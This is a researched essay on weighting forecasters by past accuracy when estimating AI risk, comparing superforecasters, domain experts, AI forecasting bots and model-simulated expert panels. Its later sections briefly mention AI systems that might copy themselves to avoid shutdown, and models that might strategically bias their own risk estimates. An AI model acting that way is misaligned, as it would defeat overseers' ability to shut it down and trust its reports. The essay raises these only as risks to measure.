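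The probabilities themselves are also a problem. A test score is a point on a scale, so a probability for the "achieved outcome" has to refer to a range, most naturally a score at least as high as the real one. If the institute calculated it that way, a forecaster who expected perfect marks on every test would have given each achieved outcome a probability of nearly 100% and beaten both groups. The ratios show that the experts' forecasts were less pessimistic. A proper score for the whole forecast would also penalise expecting too much.

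Treating each group as a single forecaster hides the differences among its members. Some superforecasters probably expected fast progress, and weighting individuals would have given them more influence, as well as the experts. The organiser would also have waited almost three years, until July 2025, for all four outcomes. ChatGPT and its successors gave everyone reason to reconsider during that time, so the new weights would have applied to risk estimates that the forecasters might no longer have held.

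The organiser's most important choice is which record to use when setting the weights. The groups scored nearly equally on the full 38 questions, so an organiser who started with weights of 90 to 10 would have had little reason to change them and would still be publishing about 3%. An organiser who used only these four AI outcomes would be publishing almost 11%. The AI record seems more relevant to AI risk, but these four questions are only part of it, since the 38 included other indicators of AI progress. The institute highlighted the four because they were surprising, so choosing them afterwards to test skill repeats the mistake of judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes.

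### The record since 2025

Later forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The table gives some of the comparisons.

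| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
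| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Year when AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

The researchers in the last row had all published at leading AI conferences, and they answered in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions chosen in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers made a very large error despite knowing the field. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that difficulty by the end of 2027.

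Todd published in October 2026, before several of the deadlines, so the early-resolution bias that Lehmann described skews the comparison towards underestimates. But the bias can't explain a score of 94% when the forecast was 32%, and some of the missed forecasts were for dates that had already passed.

Some forecasts also erred in the other direction. Todd's own forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who underestimated progress in mathematics may therefore have been about right on the economy.

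Todd's explanation of the misses may matter more for weighting than their size. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% to rise later from 10% to 12%, when steady exponential progress would take it from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate. A formula that scores every past question would keep penalising Todd for the earlier errors even though their causes no longer applied.

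Forecasters who expected very fast progress have a better record, but they overshot. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to far exceeding human abilities during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

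The grade depends on the graders' choices. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against the original model, but 0.66 times when measured against the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose all this. An organiser would still have trouble weighting them by track record, because a scenario describes one path and gives no probabilities to score.

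The outcome has thus often fallen between the predictions of fast and slow forecasters. When it does, a plain average of the two forecasts is always closer to the outcome than the worse forecast is, which is a reason to keep both even when one forecaster has the better record.

Nobody has yet published a test of whether weighting individuals by their AI scores improves later AI forecasts. The LEAP panel could provide one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the superforecasters disagreed widely among themselves, and a quarter expected a score of at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. This plan assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to those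 topics.

### From technology to politics

Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, doubts that strong records on AI will carry over to the questions that matter now. Nardo argues that people earned those records when the main questions were technical, by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. On this account, politics, international relations and culture increasingly determine how AI will turn out, and no such line predicts whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

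Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly anticipated chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then AI agents. It was roughly right about how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But it expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, such as one for a Christian coalition, and these did not arrive as described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* were also roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

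Kokotajlo's case is also some of the best evidence for weighting forecasters by their record on AI. A reader who gave *AI 2027* extra weight in early 2025 because his 2021 forecasts were holding up would have had a better guide to the next eighteen months of technical progress than the superforecasters' medians. He is one forecaster, whom people remember because his 2021 forecasts came true, and some of his accuracy may be luck. But the *AI 2027* forecasts came later, so that selection can't explain their accuracy.

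The evidence for Nardo's own claim is equally thin. It rests mostly on two scenarios that share an author, and the political misses could be errors of timing, since each expected AI to disrupt society or provoke governments sooner than it did. Much larger data sets do show that accuracy varies by subject, though. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades on 327,000 yes-or-no contracts at Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where the price of a contract serves as a probability. On Kalshi, calibration depended on the subject and on how far away the outcome was, and the effect of distance differed between subjects. An organiser who learned a correction from contracts on one subject could therefore be wrong to apply it to another, or to the same subject at a longer range.

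*The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026), an even larger study, is more encouraging. It covers about a million resolved forecasts on four platforms and in twelve subjects, over periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, even early on, when little information was available. But closer analysis found systematic over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

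An overall average can easily hide errors of that kind. Suppose 1% of the events to which the crowd gives a 70% chance concern AI, and 90% of those AI events happen. If every other forecast is perfectly calibrated, 70.2% of all the events given a 70% chance will happen, and the platform will look almost flawless. The study supports trusting crowds on the kinds of question they usually answer. It measures how well calibrated the crowd's combined forecasts are, so it can't show whether individuals who did well in one subject would do well in another, and none of the forecasts were about events decades away.

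### From five years to twenty-five

Old forecasts about the distant future are hard to score. Many were too vague to judge, as the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy observed, and others concerned things that nobody measured reliably. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022.

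One set of questions covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The other, from 1997 only, covered which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The researchers chose subjects in which change is slow but does happen. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved Yes. The table shows average Brier scores over all three periods.

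| Subject | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than generalists. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists, so they weren't just raising more alarms. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors on the border questions grew about two and a half times faster than on the nuclear questions as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why states break up. AI might resemble both cases, since the growth of computing power is more like building a bomb and the political response is more like the breakup of states.

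Forecasters who did better over five years also lost accuracy more slowly after that, which supports giving some weight to early scores. But the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The forecasters made each judgment in about a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The result shows that long-range forecasting skill can exist, but it is weak evidence of how common that skill is.

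The researchers also fitted curves to the growth in error to project it further ahead. On these projections, the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while forecasters on borders would do no better than it after about fifty years. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Answering 0% to every 25-year nuclear question would have given an error score of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

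The best way to combine forecasts also changed with the time horizon. At 5 and 10 years, the most accurate method allowed for forecasters knowing different things. At 25 years, a plain average was slightly more accurate, perhaps because most of the remaining disagreement was noise. If this pattern holds for other subjects, elaborate weighting helps least on long-range questions, where errors in the weights take longest to correct.

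The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear specialists said 11% and the generalists said 18%. No one used one in that period, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists and generalists gave almost the same figures for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so giving the specialists more weight would hardly change the long-range forecast.

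Tetlock and colleagues wrote that top forecasters are "one ill-timed nuclear war from being knocked off their ...". They recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists' average Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73. In log units, the specialists actually led by 0.12 per question, but with the war they would have trailed by 0.58. They would have needed almost five peaceful records of the same length to make up that deficit.

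They still think past accuracy should count for something. They argue that giving it no weight would require certainty that a sudden break had made past performance completely uninformative, and that people who deal in certainties tend to forecast badly. Sceptics reply that relying on past accuracy may falsely reassure people about things nobody can know. The argument against zero weight seems sound for AI, but it supports a weight of 55% just as well as one of 99%.

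### Wrong about progress, wrong about danger

Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They also gave low estimates of the chance that AI will kill most people. Their error about progress is a reason to raise those estimates only to the extent that the estimates were low because the forecasters expected slow progress.

A survey after the 2022 tournament allows a rough check. Hadshar reports respondents' median estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, with and without the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much.

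| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If the superforecasters became certain that AGI will arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise more than fourfold, to 1%, so the error about progress matters. But that would still be a sixth of the experts' figure on the same assumption, and the gap between the groups in percentage points is wider in the second row than in the first. The numbers are rough, since only 23 experts answered the second question and its wording didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. They still suggest that most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do.

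An organiser can weight forecasters separately on the timing of AGI and on its danger, much as the specialists method gives A one record for geopolitics and another for AI. The AI outcomes since 2022 are good evidence about who forecasts progress well. Applying the weights of 12 to 88 to the second row gives an extinction risk of 5.4% if AGI arrives. If those weights are used only for timing, and the forecasters are weighted equally on danger, that risk is 3.5%. No outcome so far shows which method is better, because nobody has a record on whether AGI causes extinction.

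A later project also found that forecasters agreed about AI's progress but disagreed about its danger. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the worried group gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the worried group giving this 88% and the sceptics 90%.

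The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group thought it more likely than the sceptics did that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and was less confident that society would respond adequately. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable system. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

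The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would most reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would narrow it less. An organiser who reweighted these groups after such questions resolved could therefore move the aggregate much further than the participants thought the answers justified.

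AI progress can lower people's estimates of risk. Six members of the worried group lowered theirs during the project. Three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

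## AI forecasting systems and reliance on a few models

Almost all the forecasters in the studies so far were people. As of late 2026, AI systems predict short-run events about as well as skilled humans, so an organiser who weights by track record may end up giving most of the weight to AI systems. As Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that runs it through a long research process. Many of these systems are therefore built on the same few models.

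### Level with skilled humans

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. That system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

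Some of the AI systems' success may come from copying. *The Copier Line* (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is serious, since a system that copies a good price earns a good record without adding information. An organiser who then averages the system's forecasts with the market price counts the market twice.

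Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten of its Pro Forecasters privately answer the same questions as a team of ten top bots (automated forecasters). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability, so zero is a tie. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the Pros put at 60%.

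| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individuals were still human, but the number of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine of ten in the spring to four in the summer. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not match the best humans. Simpler systems do less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built by Metaculus came 33rd of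 the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions in the spring Cup.

### Ten bots out of 274

The summer contest also provides some of the best evidence for selection. The top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the Pros gave an outcome 60%, those scores would correspond to forecasts of 59.8% and 53.2%. Treating every bot equally would have reduced accuracy by far more than most of the weighting schemes tested on humans improved it.

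In the spring, Metaculus ranked the bots on 198 questions that the Pros did not answer, then tested the best ten on 99 others. If it had picked and scored the ten on the same questions, lucky answers could have helped them get picked and raised their scores, and the result would prove little. Metaculus has used separate questions since early 2025, so it probably chose the summer team the same way. However, the selection doesn't use earlier results, and nobody could have known the full ranking while the contest was still running. Both sets of questions also came from the same few months, so a bot that guessed right about one big event in the spring could have gained on both.

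The spring analysis also varied team size. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the small teams were too small to distinguish from noise. As with human forecasters, dropping the weak bots improved the score, but relying on the top one alone did not.

However, the full field is a weak baseline. In the spring, 65 of the 173 bots belonged to Metaculus, which ran the same prompt on many different models, including weak ones, to compare them. An organiser with no scores could have removed much of that field by admitting only recent models. Metaculus also drew the Pros' questions at random from the same pool as the rest, which made skill more likely to carry over. Skill may carry over less well to a question about catastrophic damage from AI, which doesn't come from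 that pool.

### Long records in a few months

Bots can build a record much faster than people can. In the spring contest, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. The winning bot answered 288 of the 297 questions that counted. The volunteers in the geopolitical tournament described earlier answered an average of 14 questions each.

Some scoring rules give more weight to forecasters who answer more questions, even if they are no more skilled. Suppose a bot and a person each beat the panel's average by 0.05 log units on every question they answer, but the bot answers 297 questions and the person 14. If the organiser adds up these margins, counts an unanswered question as zero, and uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 1, the bot gets about 1.4 million times the person's weight. Metaculus ranks its bots by total score because a high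 average over a few questions may be luck. But two bots whose averages would have put them in the spring's top five came 21st and 41st because they had answered too few questions.

Fast feedback should also make it harder for any one system to keep an undeserved lead. Among the bots that Metaculus ran with a standard prompt, the one using OpenAI's o3 clearly won the second quarter of 2025 but was fourth by the following spring. Bot makers may also replace the underlying model mid-season, so a bot's record can partly reflect a model it no longer uses. A single bot seems unlikely to become entrenched on questions that resolve within weeks.

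The leading bots can change while the models behind them stay much the same. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, the program around the model, is worth about nine months of progress in base models, but only when the base model is already strong. Selecting for accuracy therefore tends to select for the same base models. Metaculus surveyed the spring's bot makers, and among those who replied, the ten best-placed outside its own staff all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Nine used GPT-5.4. Some combined it with other models. The maker of one bot in the top team had added xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

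### What ten similar bots are worth

Suppose n forecasters each have an error with variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches ρσ². The table applies this to bots with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The last row adds a person whose typical error is 15 points but whose errors are independent of the bots'.

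| Panel, equally weighted | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| One bot | 10 points |
| Ten independent bots | 3.2 points |
| Ten bots with a correlation of 0.8 | 9.1 points |
| A thousand bots with a correlation of 0.8 | 8.9 points |
| Ten bots with a correlation of 0.8, and the person | 8.3 points |

Kahn's formula also implies that ten bots with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones, although they would count as ten sources by their weights alone. Although the person has the worst record on the panel, adding them helps more than adding 990 further bots. The best weight for the person is 27%, which reduces the error to 7.8 points. Weighting everyone in inverse proportion to squared error, without allowing for correlation, would give the person 4%.

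In practice people's errors are not independent of the bots', since both read the same news. There is good evidence on how strongly the bots' own errors are correlated in at least one case, repeated runs of a single system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts each question ten times. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs 0.1140. This implies that random variation between runs accounts for only about 0.0047 of the single run's score. The mean of a million runs would still score about 0.1135, because averaging does not remove errors that all the runs share or uncertainty that no forecaster could eliminate.

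Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so track-record weighting favours the systems most likely to share errors.

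The 2026 evidence is mixed. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of 300 writing systems and found 172 items that all four got wrong. If each model had made independent mistakes on a fifth of the 3,000 items, all four would have missed about five of the same ones, although some items are harder than others, which may explain part of the difference. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*, about panels of models that grade other models' work. If the two effective votes were calculated with the formula above, the judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.44.

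By contrast, Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Most of the rest involved two pairs of near-duplicate models. Probability forecasts have no answer letters, so some of the agreement in multiple-choice tests may not carry over to forecasting. All of these studies used questions with known answers, and I would not use any of them to estimate the correlation between AI forecasts.

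### A weaker forecaster that improved the market

An organiser needs to know how accurate a forecaster is and how the forecaster's errors differ from everyone else's. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 forecasts about 322 questions from a prediction market. Their system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. A mixture of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106 in leave-one-out testing, better than either alone.

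Bates and Granger's formula for the best weight, rewritten in terms of scores, explains the size of that share. If G is the gap between the two Brier scores and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, the weaker forecaster should get a weight of

½ − G / (2D).

The published scores imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, which makes D about 0.043. With a gap of 0.015, the formula gives the system a weight of roughly one third. With the same accuracy but a typical difference of only 12 points, the system would have received no weight. A leaderboard shows the gap in accuracy (G) but not how much the forecasts differ (D). By the same arithmetic, a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.107, so most of the benefit came from including the system and very little from tuning its weight.

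Adding a lower-ranked source doesn't always improve a forecast. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market scored 0.097, where lower is better. Combining the system's forecasts with the market price gave a slightly worse score than the system alone, 0.079.

Disagreement among forecasts can also show where to look for more evidence. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read ten forecasts and write a better one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. It beat the average when they had it identify the points of disagreement, search for evidence on them, and change the forecast only if it was highly confident.

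Some organisers avoid choosing weights by publishing each source's forecasts separately. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by the political scientists at Bright Line Watch, presents forecasts from three AI companies' systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the systems' reasoning. Readers can at least see when the three systems disagree.

### Language models as risk experts

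SaferAI's modellers have used a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a more elaborate version based on the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their estimates. In their study, one model plays all five experts, each with a different professional background.

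The strongest results concern quantities that can be checked. The panels estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of hacking tasks, after seeing other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the two leading models' estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and missed by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average missed by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared. The experts' stated ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

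Researchers compared AI models with human panels on quantities with no known answer. In one study of AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody has measured the panels' accuracy. The models' estimates differed more from the humans' on distant or open-ended quantities. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median of 120 millimetres, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

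The five experts' answers also varied much less than their job titles would suggest. On a set of ransomware questions, different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by only 0.5 after reading the summary, while the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. A modeller who saw only the final 0.5-point spread would be far too confident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as better signs of uncertainty.

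Two models from competing companies misread one of the questions in the same way. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question asked about the size of the payment, but four of the five experts on each model's panel started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers and the average over all victims. The comparison with human estimates exposed the error, and rewording the question largely fixed it. For a risk that no human panel had estimated, the close agreement between the models might have looked reassuring.

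*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed using AI systems to estimate risk. Participants were strongly interested in simulated experts, because human specialists who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive. But the paper warns of circularity, since the systems estimating the risk share an architecture with the systems that pose it. It also warns that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. Human panels have biases too, but those biases don't come from the technology being assessed.

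### Rare, distant and conditional questions

In 2024, ForecastBench included a question similar to the cyberattack example, on whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The deadline was only months away, so a forecast near zero was easy to make and would give almost no information about who understands the risk of such an attack by 2030.

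Extremising also poses a risk for AI forecasts of rare events. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so Alur and colleagues extremise the final forecast by multiplying its log-odds by about 1.73. This improved the average Brier score, mostly through forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The same adjustment would lower a 10% forecast of a cyberattack to 2.2%, below the ministry's 5% threshold, and a 5% forecast to 0.6%. These lower forecasts may be more accurate, but we can't tell from scores on common events.

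Risk models also depend heavily on conditional estimates, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a certain AI model. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

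AI forecasting systems are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one. One miss at 5% is weak evidence about calibration, but it fits a longer pattern of underestimating AI progress. This time the AI systems made the same error as the people, so an organiser who added them to a panel for a second opinion would have received the same forecast.

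The institute is trying to test AI systems' forecasts on causal questions by using a game in place of real history. The systems forecast events in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like. Researchers could also run thousands of games to test forecasts of an event that happens in 1% of them, enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 3%. It is as uncertain whether a track record from the game would carry over to real catastrophes as it is for a track record from elections.
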